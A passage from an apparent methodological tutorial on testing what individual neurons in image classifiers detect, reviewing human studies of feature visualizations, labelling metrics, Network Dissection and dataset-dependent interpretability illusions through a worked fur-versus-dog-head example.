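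Results for individual neurons sometimes differed greatly from the average. For mixed4d:451, four of the ten participants chose correctly with synthetic references and nine with photographs. For mixed5b:844, nine chose correctly with synthetic references and four with photographs. Ten answers per condition is a small sample, but these results suggest that photographs are not the better guide for every neuron.

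People were also sometimes right for no obvious reason. The synthetic references for mixed4a:486 showed eyes on both the strong and weak sides, which should have been confusing, yet eight of the ten participants chose the correct photograph. Borowski and colleagues say the correct answers often surprised them.

### Whether natural references had an unfair advantage

The comparison arguably favours photographs. The queries are photographs, so a participant with natural references compares photographs with photographs, and here both came from the same dataset and even the same top 110 images. A participant with synthetic references first has to work out what a swirl of fur and colour would look like in an ordinary picture.

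Borowski and colleagues reply that such explanations are meant to show how neurons behave on natural inputs, so a test should use natural inputs. They add that supporters of feature visualization had presented its not relying on natural images as an advantage, because the optimisation can then isolate what the neuron is sensitive to. If so, the synthetic images should have helped people in this test, but they helped less than photographs did.

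This reply is good if the goal is to predict which photographs will activate a neuron, but less convincing if the goal is to find out *why* they activate it. Suppose a neuron responds only to fur, but its top 110 photographs all show the faces of shaggy dogs. A participant with natural references might conclude that the neuron detects dog faces and still correctly choose the sheepdog over the fire engine. A participant who had rightly concluded from synthetic images that it detects fur would make the same choice. The 92% result shows that photographs are good for predicting responses to other photographs of the same kind, but a confound such as the dog's face can improve that prediction as much as the real cause does.

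The synthetic reference images activated the neurons about ten times as strongly as the reference photographs did. The team tried to match the activations by stopping the optimisation early, but the resulting images had little contrast and hardly showed anything meaningful.

A separate problem affects both kinds of reference. Some participants said they worked by elimination, choosing the other query once they recognised the weak one. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured how well people can score this way. They kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the exact middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the neuron. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on the network ResNet-50 and 53.6% on a vision transformer, ViT-B/32.

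Earlier work rated ResNet-50 as slightly easier to interpret than ViT-B/32 (83% against 80%), but ViT-B/32 comes out ahead when the scores are measured from these new baselines. No one has published the equivalent baseline for Borowski's neurons in InceptionV1, but some of the 82% presumably came from elimination as well. Elimination is less of a concern in the condition with a single strong reference, because participants saw no weak references. In that condition, participants shown synthetic images scored 14 points above chance.

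### Predicting what happens when part of the photograph is covered

If a feature visualization shows what causes a response, it should help people predict what happens when someone removes the cause. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a second forced-choice task, again on InceptionV1. The two queries were copies of one strongly activating photograph, each with a plain 90 × 90 pixel square covering a different part, about 16% of the image. The researchers tried all the possible positions and used the two that left the neuron's activation highest and lowest. Participants chose which copy still activated the neuron more.

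This is much closer to the question about mixed4a:143. If the photograph shows a whole sheepdog, the squares might cover its face in one copy and its flank in the other. Someone who thinks the neuron detects dog heads should then choose a different copy from someone who thinks it detects fur.

The study recruited 323 people online, and two of its authors also did the task as experts. Online participants were right 67% of the time with nine synthetic references, about as often with photographs, and 60% of the time with no references. Natural references therefore no longer had an advantage over synthetic ones in this task, and neither kind added much to what people could guess from the photograph itself. Choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered gives 63% accuracy.

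The researchers also tested two hybrids. One mixed five photographs with four synthetic images, which is roughly how people use them in practice. The other used photographs with everything blurred except the patch that most affected the neuron's activation. People did about as well with either hybrid as with the plain photographs. The two experts, who had designed the task and were certainly motivated, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants.

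A 90-pixel square can cover both an eye and the fur around it, so some of the photographs may not have contained a clear difference to predict. Accuracy tended to rise when the two squares had more unequal effects on the activation. The study shows that ordinary viewers, and even experts, extract little causal information from synthetic images, but for these reasons it is not evidence that the images contain none. The diverse images of mixed4a:143 helped Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert to separate fur from heads, but they had looked at one neuron at length, while the online participants took between 4 and 9 seconds per trial.

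In a similar task from 2023, Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the 2017 method and with no visualization. According to a later account in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), the type of visualization significantly affected how often people chose correctly, based on data from 174 participants. However, the neurons came from the output layer, where each one stands for a whole category such as a breed of dog, so the result is a poor guide to a texture neuron in the middle of a network.

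### Photographs below the very top

The 2020 experiments used only photographs from the extremes of activation. The strong queries and references together were the top 110 photographs, or 0.2% of the validation set. For a fur neuron, at least 5,890 of the set's 6,000 photographs of dogs fall outside that group, and the experiments could not show whether a hypothesis predicts the neuron's activation for them. Borowski and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to less extreme queries.

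Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this on two versions of ResNet-50. They kept the same references but took the query photographs from around the 99th percentile of the neuron's activations instead of the very top. Such photographs still activate the neuron more than about 99% of the others do. Accuracy fell almost to chance with synthetic references. It also dropped sharply with natural references, and kept dropping at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

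The weaker photographs may have activated the neurons for a different reason, one that the references could not show. The researchers looked at the distribution of activations and found one smooth hump that tapers off, with no separate peak of very strong responses. They take this as a sign that the extreme and less extreme photographs belong to the same regime. This is suggestive, but a smooth distribution could still have several causes. For example, a neuron might respond very strongly to long fur and less strongly to grass, and the two groups of responses could blend into a single slope.

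This is probably the most important result in the series for someone testing a fur hypothesis. The synthetic images stopped helping people at about the threshold suggested earlier for a "strong" response, an activation that only 1% of photographs exceed. The finding comes from ResNet-50, and the drop may be smaller in InceptionV1. But it is a good reason not to assume that a hypothesis that fits the top twenty photographs also fits photographs that activate the neuron less strongly.

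The same study tested whether newer and larger networks are easier to interpret. It covered nine models, from InceptionV1 with 6.8 million weights to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million, and collected more than 130,000 responses across all levels of difficulty. On the easy version of the task, people scored around 80% for all nine models with photographs as references, and none of the newer models was easier than InceptionV1. Photographs were more helpful than synthetic images in every comparison the study made between them. Synthetic images from a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples were considerably more helpful than those from the ordinary version, but still less helpful than photographs.

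### Replacing the participants with a similarity measure

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing people on the roughly seven thousand neurons of InceptionV1 would cost about 25,000 dollars. A year later, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participants with a program that does the same task by comparing images (*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, 2024). The program uses DreamSim, a measure of visual similarity fitted to human judgements.

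Write $s(q, E)$ for the average similarity between a query $q$ and a set of references $E$. With $q^+$ and $q^-$ for the strong and weak queries, and $E^+$ and $E^-$ for the strong and weak references, the program's probability of choosing correctly is

$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[\,s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-) - s(q^-,E^+) + s(q^-,E^-)\,\big]\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets how decisively the program reacts to a difference in similarity. If the sheepdog looks more like the strong references than the weak ones, and the fire engine doesn't, the bracket is positive and $p$ rises above 0.5. The average of $p$ over 20 such trials is the neuron's Machine Interpretability Score.

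Across the neurons in the 2023 data, the score had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy. The researchers estimate that noise in the human answers would have limited any measure to about 0.82. For InceptionV1 and ResNet-50, they then picked the neurons with the highest and lowest scores among those that nobody had tested, and tested them with 236 new participants. People did best on the neurons with the highest scores and worst on those with the lowest. The researchers also applied the method to 835 models, and the results indicated that more accurate classifiers tend to have neurons that are harder to interpret.

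DreamSim compares how images look, without access to the neuron or any hypothesis about fur or heads. If that is enough to predict which neurons people find easy, people may also be solving the task largely by matching appearances. A high score means that the neuron's strongly activating images look alike and differ from the weakly activating ones. If a neuron's top photographs all showed terriers, the score would be high whether the neuron was responding to the fur, the eyes or the whole dog.

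*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) took a related approach, using computed measures of how clear, similar or polysemantic a neuron's example images appear. In a comparison with more than 218 participants, the measures often did better than the people. These measures are also judgements about the example images, and they have the same limit.

### Newer tasks in 2025 and 2026

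Recent studies have mostly stopped using forced choice and InceptionV1. Colin and colleagues show participants a MACO image, nine strongly activating photographs and heatmaps of where the feature responds in them. Participants then click where they expect the feature to respond in a new photograph. They can't succeed by eliminating a wrong photograph, and a click on a dog's flank means something different from a click on its eyes. The task could therefore distinguish the two hypotheses about mixed4a:143, which a choice between a sheepdog and a fire engine cannot do.

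They applied it to sparse-autoencoder features from six vision transformers. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, median scores ranged from 71 for DINOv2, a model trained without labels, to 86 for an ordinary transformer trained to classify images. This is mildly encouraging for InceptionV1, which was also trained with labels. But every participant saw the synthetic image and the photographs together, so the scores don't show how much the synthetic image contributed.

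In a second task, participants described each feature in their own words and rated their confidence. They were most confident about DINOv2, even though people had done worst on that model in the clicking task and independent descriptions of its features agreed least, so confidence in a reading does not guarantee that it is correct.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses a task that is even closer to an actual hypothesis test. Participants looked at five strongly activating images, named the concept, and then predicted whether the activation on other images would be low, medium or high. This task includes the middle of the range, which the forced choice leaves out. The study was small, with 21 initial participants and only two features (bare branches and bodies of water) from a model of bird photographs.

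User studies of improved visualization methods mainly measure whether the images are clear. Görgün and colleagues report that people found VITAL's images more understandable than those of older methods. Zhou and colleagues had four people and two language models rate sets of synthetic images for 100 features, without knowing which method had produced them, and their own method received higher ratings than MACO. A clear image is easier to turn into a hypothesis, but that hypothesis may still be wrong.

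### Using both kinds of image to form the hypothesis

The studies from 2020 to 2024 are still the closest evidence on InceptionV1's inner neurons, and they give no reason to rely on synthetic images alone. People interpret photographs faster than synthetic images and predict other strongly activating photographs better from them. But photographs are worse for separating things that occur together, and the synthetic images of mixed4a:143 were useful for that.

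Showing people both kinds of image at once didn't raise their accuracy in the 2021 study. The reason to use both is instead that they fail on different units. Participants did badly on mixed4d:451 with synthetic images and on mixed5b:844 with photographs, and in each case the other kind of image would have prevented the failure. When the two kinds suggest different hypotheses, such as a dog's head and fur, the disagreement also shows which photographs to look for next.

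Photographs that helped to form the hypothesis can't then test it. In Experiment I, Borowski and colleagues checked that participants were paying attention by including trials in which one query was a copy of a reference image. Participants got 178 of these 180 trials right, but they only had to spot the copy, which required no idea of what the neuron detects. Someone who studies the top fifty photographs, concludes that the neuron detects fur and then confirms that the top fifty show fur has done much the same thing. It is safer to set some photographs aside before looking at any activations.

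One person can then run a small version of the experiment on a single neuron. They write down the hypothesis, take 20 pairs from the photographs they set aside, predict which photograph in each pair activates the neuron more, and only then compute the activations. Someone guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. The pairs have to be harder than those used in 2020, though. Under either hypothesis about mixed4a:143, a sheepdog should activate the neuron more than a fire engine, so that pair can't distinguish between them. A sheepdog's flank paired with a Weimaraner's face can, because the two hypotheses lead to different predictions.

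## Choosing the photographs and measuring the response

Twenty pairs of photographs can expose a bad guess about a neuron, but measuring how much of its response comes from fur and how much from dogs takes several hundred photographs. It also requires decisions that are best made before seeing the results, because they are easy to adjust afterward to fit a preferred conclusion.

### Setting the threshold before the test

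According to the hypothesis, visible hair activates neuron mixed4a:143 "strongly". Someone who sets the threshold for "strongly" after seeing the activations can nearly always find one that suits the hypothesis. They could set it low enough to count furry photographs that activated the neuron only moderately, or high enough to exclude many unrelated photographs that also activated it.

A researcher can set the threshold using photographs outside the test. They could run 10,000 random training photographs through the network and take the 100th highest activation, which 1% of them reach. It would help to set a looser threshold at the same time, such as the activation that 20% reach. About 12% of ImageNet's photographs show dogs, and others show cats, bears and rabbits, so a threshold that only 1% of photographs reach must exclude most of the photographs that show fur.

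### Photographs that played no part in the hypothesis

If the hypothesis came from synthetic images and training photographs, all 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set are still available for the test. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) advises scoring a description on data that wasn't used to produce it. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) used 70% of its images to write descriptions, 10% to tune the method and 20% to score the results. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), which tests automatic labels on newer networks, also reports its results on held-out images.

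Published examples can undo this separation without anyone noticing. Borowski and colleagues took their reference photographs from the validation set, so anyone who has studied a neuron's reference photographs should exclude them when testing that neuron.

### Sampling every level of activation

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found that people's predictions fell almost to chance on photographs just below the top of a neuron's range. Those weaker responses also affect the network's output. Oikarinen and Weng set each neuron of ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and measured how the network's accuracy and error changed on each validation photograph. On average, the 15 photographs that activated a neuron most accounted for 0.258% of its total effect, the top 100 for 1.5%, and the top tenth for 31%. These totals count increases and decreases alike, so they include many tiny changes on unrelated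 photographs, but the top 15 would account for a small share under any reasonable measure.

Oikarinen and Weng also describe neuron 136 in one of ResNet-50's last layers, which activates strongly for snow and skiing and more weakly for dog-like animals. Someone who looked only at its top twenty photographs would call it a snow detector and miss its response to dog-like animals.

A random sample, by contrast, contains hardly any strong activations. For *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata divided the activations of mixed3b:379 into bins 100 units wide and drew the same number of images from each. Without seeing the activations, he then sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing the wrong way. The groups separated cleanly by activation.

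A sample drawn this way over-represents strong activations, so each bin has to be weighted by its real size:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\sum_b N_b\,\hat{p}_b}{\sum_b N_b}$$

Here $N_b$ is the number of photographs in bin $b$ of the whole collection, and $\hat{p}_b$ is the share of the labelled photographs from that bin that show fur. In an invented example with two bins, the upper bin holds 500 photographs and the lower holds 49,500. If 40 of 50 labelled photographs from the upper bin show fur and 5 of 50 from the lower bin do, the raw share is 45%, but the weighted estimate for the collection is 10.7%.

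The example also shows how much mistakes in labelling the lower bin can distort the estimate, which implies 400 furry photographs in the upper bin and 4,950 in the lower. If the labeller had wrongly seen fur in two of the five lower photographs, the second figure should have been 2,970. *Curve Detectors* gives no precision-recall curve because clear curves are rare, and errors among the huge number of weak activations would have dominated the result. Fur is more common than clear curves, which helps, but it is still sensible to label many more photographs from the lowest bin than from the others.

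Cammarata and colleagues also weight each level of activation by how much it contributes to the neuron's average output, so a photograph with an activation of 200 counts twice as much as one with 100. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the output of mixed3b:379, although strong responses were too rare to see on an ordinary plot of the distribution.

### Turning a photograph into one number

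Borowski and colleagues resized each photograph to 256 × 256 pixels, kept the central 224 × 224, and averaged the neuron's output over all positions. Each of these steps can change the result for fur.

The crop keeps 77% of the area, so a labeller may see a dog's head near the edge that is missing from the network's input. Labellers should look at the cropped version. Resizing to a square distorts the picture. A photograph of 500 × 375 pixels shrinks to 51% of its width but 68% of its height, so vertical hairs come out thinner than horizontal ones. Scaling the shorter side to 256 pixels and then cropping avoids the distortion but cuts more from the sides. Either method is defensible if the researcher records the choice and applies it to every photograph.

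Borowski and colleagues also took the output before the network replaced negative values with zero, which can greatly change the mean. In the earlier example, a small terrier produced an activation of 50 at ten positions and 0 at the other 186. If those zeros had been −5 before the replacement, the mean would be −2.2 instead of 2.6, and the terrier would rank below a photograph that produced an output of 0 at every position.

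The maximum activation across positions suits the hypothesis about mixed4a:143 better than the mean, because the hypothesis concerns patches of hair, and a patch in one corner ought to count. The maximum also has a location, so the researcher can check whether the region of at most 107 pixels that produced it contains the dog's coat or the rug behind it. Its weakness is that one odd position can decide the result. The mean is common in this literature and measures how much a photograph as a whole activates the neuron. A reasonable compromise is to name the maximum as the main measure in advance and report the mean as well. If fur scores higher only on the mean, the explanation may be that furry animals fill more of the frame.

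The record should also identify the trained weights. In the copy that comes with Lucid, one branch of mixed4a has 204 channels instead of the 208 in the published design. If the channels follow the published order, channel 143 has the same number in both, but channels in later branches are numbered four lower in Lucid's copy.

### Four groups of photographs

The sample across the activation range shows what activates the neuron. Separating fur from dogs requires a different sample, which the researcher chooses by what the photographs show, regardless of their activations. ImageNet's categories supply candidates for all four combinations:

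| Photographs | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Dogs with visible fur | Old English sheepdogs, komondors, chows |
| Dogs with little visible fur | Weimaraners, Mexican hairless dogs |
| Fur without a dog | Persian cats, Angora rabbits, fur coats |
| Neither | fire engines, violins, wooden spoons |

The "neither" group includes violins and spoons because a neuron that responds to the colour of fur might also respond to smooth brown objects, and because a spoon was one of the objects that activated mixed4a:143. If the group contained only fire engines and lighthouses, almost any fur hypothesis would look good.

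Category names are only enough to make a shortlist, because a photograph of a sheepdog may show a distant white dot, and one of a Mexican hairless may show a dog in a woolly jumper. Two people who haven't seen the activations should independently label each cropped photograph by a written rule, such as whether separate hairs are visible over at least half of it. It also helps to mix the groups and take breaks, since after looking at hundreds of curves, Cammarata could no longer tell whether the faint ones were really there.

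The groups of photographs should otherwise be as similar as possible. If the furry dogs are mostly close-ups and the Weimaraners mostly stand in fields, the comparison is partly between near and distant animals. Controlling for heads matters most for this neuron, because the rival hypothesis is about them. Each group of animals should therefore include some photographs with no head visible, and the photographs of fur coats add examples of fur without an animal.

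Suppose the four groups gave the following mean activations. All the numbers are invented.

| | Visible fur | Little or no fur |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 8.0 | 2.5 |
| No dog | 7.0 | 0.5 |

The effect of fur is the average difference between the columns, and the effect of a dog is the average difference between the rows:

$$\text{fur} = \frac{(8.0-2.5)+(7.0-0.5)}{2} = 6.0 \qquad \text{dog} = \frac{(8.0-7.0)+(2.5-0.5)}{2} = 1.5$$

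Fur therefore raises the activation four times as much as a dog does. Simply comparing dog photographs with other photographs would have hidden this. If 90% of the dogs had visible fur and 20% of the other photographs did, the dogs would average 7.45 and the rest 1.80. The difference of 5.65 would look like strong evidence for a dog detector, although most of it would come from fur.

Averaging the two rows into one "effect of fur" would be misleading unless fur has a similar effect in both. Here it adds 5.5 for dogs and 6.5 elsewhere, so the effects of fur and dogs roughly add up. If fur without a dog had produced 1.0 instead of 7.0, fur would still add 5.5 for dogs but only 0.5 elsewhere, and the neuron would be responding to furry dogs in particular.

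With $n$ photographs in each group and a standard deviation of $s$ within groups, the standard error of either effect is $s/\sqrt{n}$. If $s$ is 1 and each group has 100 photographs, the standard error is 0.1, so the dog effect of 1.5 would be small but real. It could still come from something that appears in photographs of dogs but not of cats or fur coats, such as a collar or a lawn, and only edited photographs can rule that out.

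### Precision and recall for "dog" and for "fur"

Group means show which property matters more, but not how well a label such as "fur" describes the neuron across a whole collection. Precision and recall measure this:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{photographs with the concept above the threshold}}{\text{all photographs above the threshold}}$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{photographs with the concept above the threshold}}{\text{all photographs with the concept}}$$

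Suppose the neuron passes the looser threshold on these shares of the validation set. The shares and the number of other furry animals are again invented, and for simplicity every dog counts as furry.

| Photographs | Number | Share above threshold | Number above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 6,000 | 70% | 4,200 |
| Other furry animals | 5,000 | 60% | 3,000 |
| Everything else | 39,000 | 2% | 780 |
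| All | 50,000 | 16% | 7,980 |

Precision is 53% for "dog" (4,200 out of 7,980) and 90% for "fur" (7,200 out of 7,980). Recall is 70% for "dog" and 65% for "fur" (7,200 out of 11,000). Someone who reported only recall would prefer "dog", even though nearly half of the photographs above the threshold show no dog.

Only 500 of the 50,000 photographs would pass the stricter threshold, so recall for "fur" could not exceed 4.5% even if all 500 showed fur. Low recall at a strict threshold is therefore not evidence against the hypothesis.

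Precision also depends on the share of photographs in the collection that show the concept, so a precision figure means little without that share. If photographs without fur replaced most of the dog photographs, leaving dogs in only 0.5% of the collection, the precision of "dog" would fall from 53% to 4%, although the neuron would be the same and recall would stay at 70%.

### Why the nine strongest photographs can all show dogs

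In the example above, the neuron passes the threshold on 3,000 photographs of other furry animals, but the nine photographs that activate it most strongly could still all be of dogs.

Nine photographs are about one in 900 of those above the threshold, and a single breed has 50 photographs in the validation set. If the komondor's corded coat activated the neuron most strongly, all nine could be komondors without any other change to the table.

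A slight preference for dogs can have the same result. Suppose the activations in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, around the earlier means of 8.0 for furry dogs and 7.0 for fur without a dog. A photograph of a furry dog is then about 43 times as likely to produce an activation above 11 as a photograph from the other group. The imbalance would be smaller if real activations fall off more slowly than a bell curve, as they may (those of mixed3b:379 fell off exponentially). But the top of a ranking still exaggerates small preferences, and most published dataset examples come from there.

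### Which scores can be trusted

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng tested 18 scores that researchers use to judge a neuron's label. They treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity, so their meanings of precision and recall are the reverse of those used here.

They start with a neuron that responds to pets. They show it a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and only the first three activate it. "Pet" has a precision and recall of 1. "Animal" also has a precision of 1, since everything that activates the neuron is an animal, but its recall is 0.5. "Dog" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.67. Both measures are needed to identify the correct label, because "animal", which is too broad, has the same precision as "pet", and "dog", which is too narrow, has the same recall.

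Their two tests generalise this. One deletes half of the correct labels at random, and the other adds false labels until the number has doubled. A useful score should fall both times. The researchers tried this on vision and language models and counted a score as passing if it fell for more than 90% of neurons. Five passed:

- the correlation between activation and label;
- cosine similarity, a close relative of correlation;
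- the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall;
- intersection over union, the number of photographs that have the concept and pass the threshold, divided by the number that do either;
- the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds.

For the invented neuron above, "fur" scores higher than "dog" on both F1 (0.76 against 0.60) and intersection over union (0.61 against 0.43). On neurons whose correct label was known, mostly because they represented an output category, correlation was the best score for identifying that label. It also needs no threshold, so it is a good main score for this test.

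Some popular scores failed. One is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures how often a photograph with the concept activates the neuron more than one without it. Suppose a neuron responds perfectly to something in 1% of photographs, and half of those photographs lose their label. The label now covers half of what it should, but the AUC drops only from 1 to about 0.997, because the mislabeled photographs make up only about 0.5% of those without the label.

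The difference in mean activation between photographs with and without a concept failed for a similar reason. The effects of fur and dog calculated earlier are such differences. They are still useful for separating two properties that occur together. But if the "visible fur" group had contained only long golden coats, the effect of fur could have been just as large, and the photographs would not have shown how the neuron responds to short black coats.

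Oikarinen and colleagues also found that correlation stopped working when half of the sample came from the top 0.2% of activations and the other half was random. Such a sample behaves much like one containing only top photographs, and it gives broad labels scores that are too high. This is another reason to weight each bin by its real size.

Recall tends to get less attention than precision, because dataset examples show only what activates a neuron. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for what fails to activate features from a language model. For each feature, a second language model read texts that activated it and wrote ten similar ones, and the researchers counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. Of 1,347 features that seemed highly interpretable, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.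 Human raters judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it, so poor imitations don't explain the failures.

Only 6% of the interpretable features had this problem, although the researchers had already filtered out many features, so the true rate could be different. The equivalent test for photographs is to find 50 held-out photographs that closely resemble the neuron's top examples and count how many pass the threshold. If half of the photographs of shaggy sheepdogs fail, "fur" is too broad a label.

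Computer-generated photographs would be quicker to collect, but Oikarinen and colleagues point out that their prompts are incomplete labels. An image made from the prompt "a sofa" may include a furry cushion, and a test that uses the prompt as the label will count the neuron's response to the cushion as a mistake. Scores that depend on such images favour labels that are too narrow. There is a further risk with *LINE* (2026), an automatic method that uses a language model and an image generator to refine its labels. For a polysemantic neuron, it may improve its score by pursuing only one of the things the neuron responds to.

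### Automatic labels and the neuron for whiskers

Labelling photographs by hand is practical for one neuron but not for thousands. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated the work. They assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels that show the concept. The method then takes four steps for each neuron:

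1. Compute the activation map for every image, and find the activation that only 0.5% of all positions exceed.
2. Enlarge each map to the size of the image, and mark the region above that threshold.
3. Compare this region with the pixels labelled for each concept.
4. Give the neuron the best-matching label, if the match is good enough.

The measure of the match is intersection over union again, this time counted in pixels:

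$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

where $M_k(x)$ is the region of image $x$ that activates neuron $k$ above its threshold, and $L_c(x)$ is the region that shows concept $c$. The authors counted a neuron as a detector if this exceeded 0.04.

That threshold is low, since two regions of the same size can meet it with an overlap of just under 8%. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises it as surprisingly low and unexplained. Bau and colleagues had already said that other thresholds change how many neurons count as detectors in every network but leave the order of the networks the same. This is a fair defence of using the method to compare networks, which was their main purpose, but it does little for someone who wants to know what one neuron detects.

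The InceptionV1 neuron mixed3b:372 appears to detect left-pointing whiskers, but its best-correlated label was "cat". Broden could not have a label for left-pointing whiskers, because it merges labels that differ only in position, such as left and right. It also counts the parts of a cat as "cat". Suppose a neuron marks exactly the whiskers, which cover 5% of each cat's pixels. Its overlap with "cat" is then 0.05, which is enough for the neuron to get that label, although it doesn't respond to the other 95% of the animal.

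Other neurons in mixed3b had similar labels, naming objects that such an early layer could hardly recognise. From their dataset examples, these neurons looked like detectors of curves, boundaries or eyes. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that the method is only as good as its collection of concepts. In one of their examples, the method gave the label "crosswalk" to a neuron that a person had described as detecting horizontal lines.

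In their human evaluation, raters looked at the image patches that most activated each neuron of AlexNet, an older network, and judged whether a label described most of them. They accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer and 54% to 59% in the three layers before it, compared with 76% to 91% for labels that people had written. The evaluation covered only neurons that people had already found interpretable. An automatic label for a neuron in the middle of a network, such as mixed4a:143, is therefore a suggestion to test.

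The four groups for testing mixed3b:372 would be cats with visible whiskers, cats seen from behind, seals and otters with whiskers, and animals with neither. If the seals activated the neuron about as strongly as the cats' faces did, "cat" would be the wrong label. Flipping the photographs left to right would then show whether the direction of the whiskers matters.

### Repeating the test on a second source

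What a neuron appears to respond to can depend on which collection the photographs come from. The best-known demonstration of this used text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied individual neurons in Google's language model BERT. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones began with dates and described historical events. In a sample from novels, they described people pulling objects out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have formed a clear but mistaken idea of the neuron.

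Two people looked at the ten sentences that most activated each of 25 neurons, in sets drawn from different collections of text. They agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the sets, compared with 14% for random sentences. Each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns on average across four collections. The researchers attributed this partly to the collections containing different kinds of language, so the top sentences differed in kind too. The differences were large enough that a simple classifier could identify which collection a sentence came from using BERT's internal activity.

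Vision networks may do better than BERT. In BERT, random combinations of neurons produced apparent patterns as often as single neurons did, so the single neurons may have had no special meaning. Bau and colleagues ran a comparable check on AlexNet and found that random combinations matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original neurons, which suggests that individual neurons in that network are meaningful units.

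The labels given to neurons in vision networks depend heavily on the photographs used to assign them. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) applied Network Dissection to a scene-recognition network, once with ADE20k, which consists largely of scenes, and once with Pascal. Both are parts of the Broden dataset. Of the 123 neurons that received a label from both, 69 received radically different ones (this figure is from the appendix; the main text has 60). Neuron 239 was labelled a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal.

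Polysemantic neurons could explain this, since a neuron might respond to both pool tables and horses. The researchers checked by measuring each neuron's overlap with both of its labels in both collections. The other label also reached 0.04 in only 7 of the 69 cases. More likely, many of the labels were poor to begin with. Neuron 257 was labeled "tent" with an overlap of 0.042, barely above the minimum, while its label from Pascal, "bus", had an overlap of 0.279. When no available concept fits well, the label depends on which objects are common in the collection. The neuron computes the same function in both cases, so a description that named the right visual property should hold for both.

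Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using photographs similar to those the network trained on, whereas Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several collections. For mixed4a:143, one can follow both recommendations by taking the main result from the validation set, which is as close to the training photographs as possible, and then using a second source to check whether that result holds elsewhere.

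The second source has to contain enough dogs. In the versions that Ramaswamy and colleagues used, dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's 10,103 images (about 1,200) but only 0.5% of ADE20k's 19,733 (about 100). Pascal is the better choice, because a hundred images would barely fill one of the four groups and would not include enough short-haired dogs for another. Dogs may fill a different share of the frame in Pascal than in the validation set, so their average size is worth measuring in both.

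If the effect of fur is much smaller on Pascal, scale is the first thing to check. A dog's size in the frame affects how thick its hairs are in pixels, and the neuron may respond only to a certain range of thickness. If so, rescaling the Pascal photographs until their dogs are about the size of those in the validation set should restore the response. If it doesn't, the description "fur" probably omits something that ImageNet's furry animals have in common.

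## Why a neuron may treat synthetic images and photographs differently

A neuron's feature visualization may be covered in fur even though held-out photographs of sheepdogs hardly activate the neuron. The neuron may not detect fur, or the optimised image, which is an unusual input, may produce a high activation in a way that no photograph does. Before dropping the fur hypothesis, one has to know what a synthetic image can establish and how it can mislead.

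### What the causal argument establishes

Olah and colleagues base their causal argument on the fact that the optimisation adds everything in a synthetic image to make the neuron respond more. They use photographs to test the neuron in practice. The feature visualization of their dog-head detector has an impossible geometry, so no photograph could match it. They still found the visualization very informative, and the dataset examples supported their reading.

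A few details in a feature visualization may be there for reasons other than raising the neuron's activation. The diversity term can add eyes, for example. Optimising in the Fourier representation changes whole waves, so a step that raises the activation in one place also alters pixels elsewhere. Traces of the starting noise can also survive. Running the optimisation several times from different noise helps, because a detail that appears in every run is less likely to be an accident.

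A more serious limit is that each step responds to the gradient at the current image. A change that raises the activation there may do nothing in a different image. Take an invented neuron with the activation

$$a = 10F + 4FN$$

where $F$ is the amount of fur in the image and $N$ the amount of nose, each from 0 to 1. The optimisation pushes both to 1, which gives an activation of 14, and removing the nose from the finished image would cost 4. A photograph of a fur coat ($F=1$, $N=0$) gives 10. A photograph of a hairless dog's face ($F=0$, $N=1$) gives 0. The nose really does cause part of the response to the synthetic image, but only because fur surrounds it. Someone who read "fur and noses" from the image and then tested noses on hairless dogs would find a mismatch, although the optimisation had worked perfectly.

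### How far synthetic images exceed photographs

Synthetic images usually activate a neuron much more strongly than photographs do. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) observed a large gap in the network ResNet-50. The gap was smaller in a version trained to resist adversarial examples, where some units responded slightly more to a photograph than to their synthetic image. A large gap can arise even when both kinds of image activate the neuron for the same reason.

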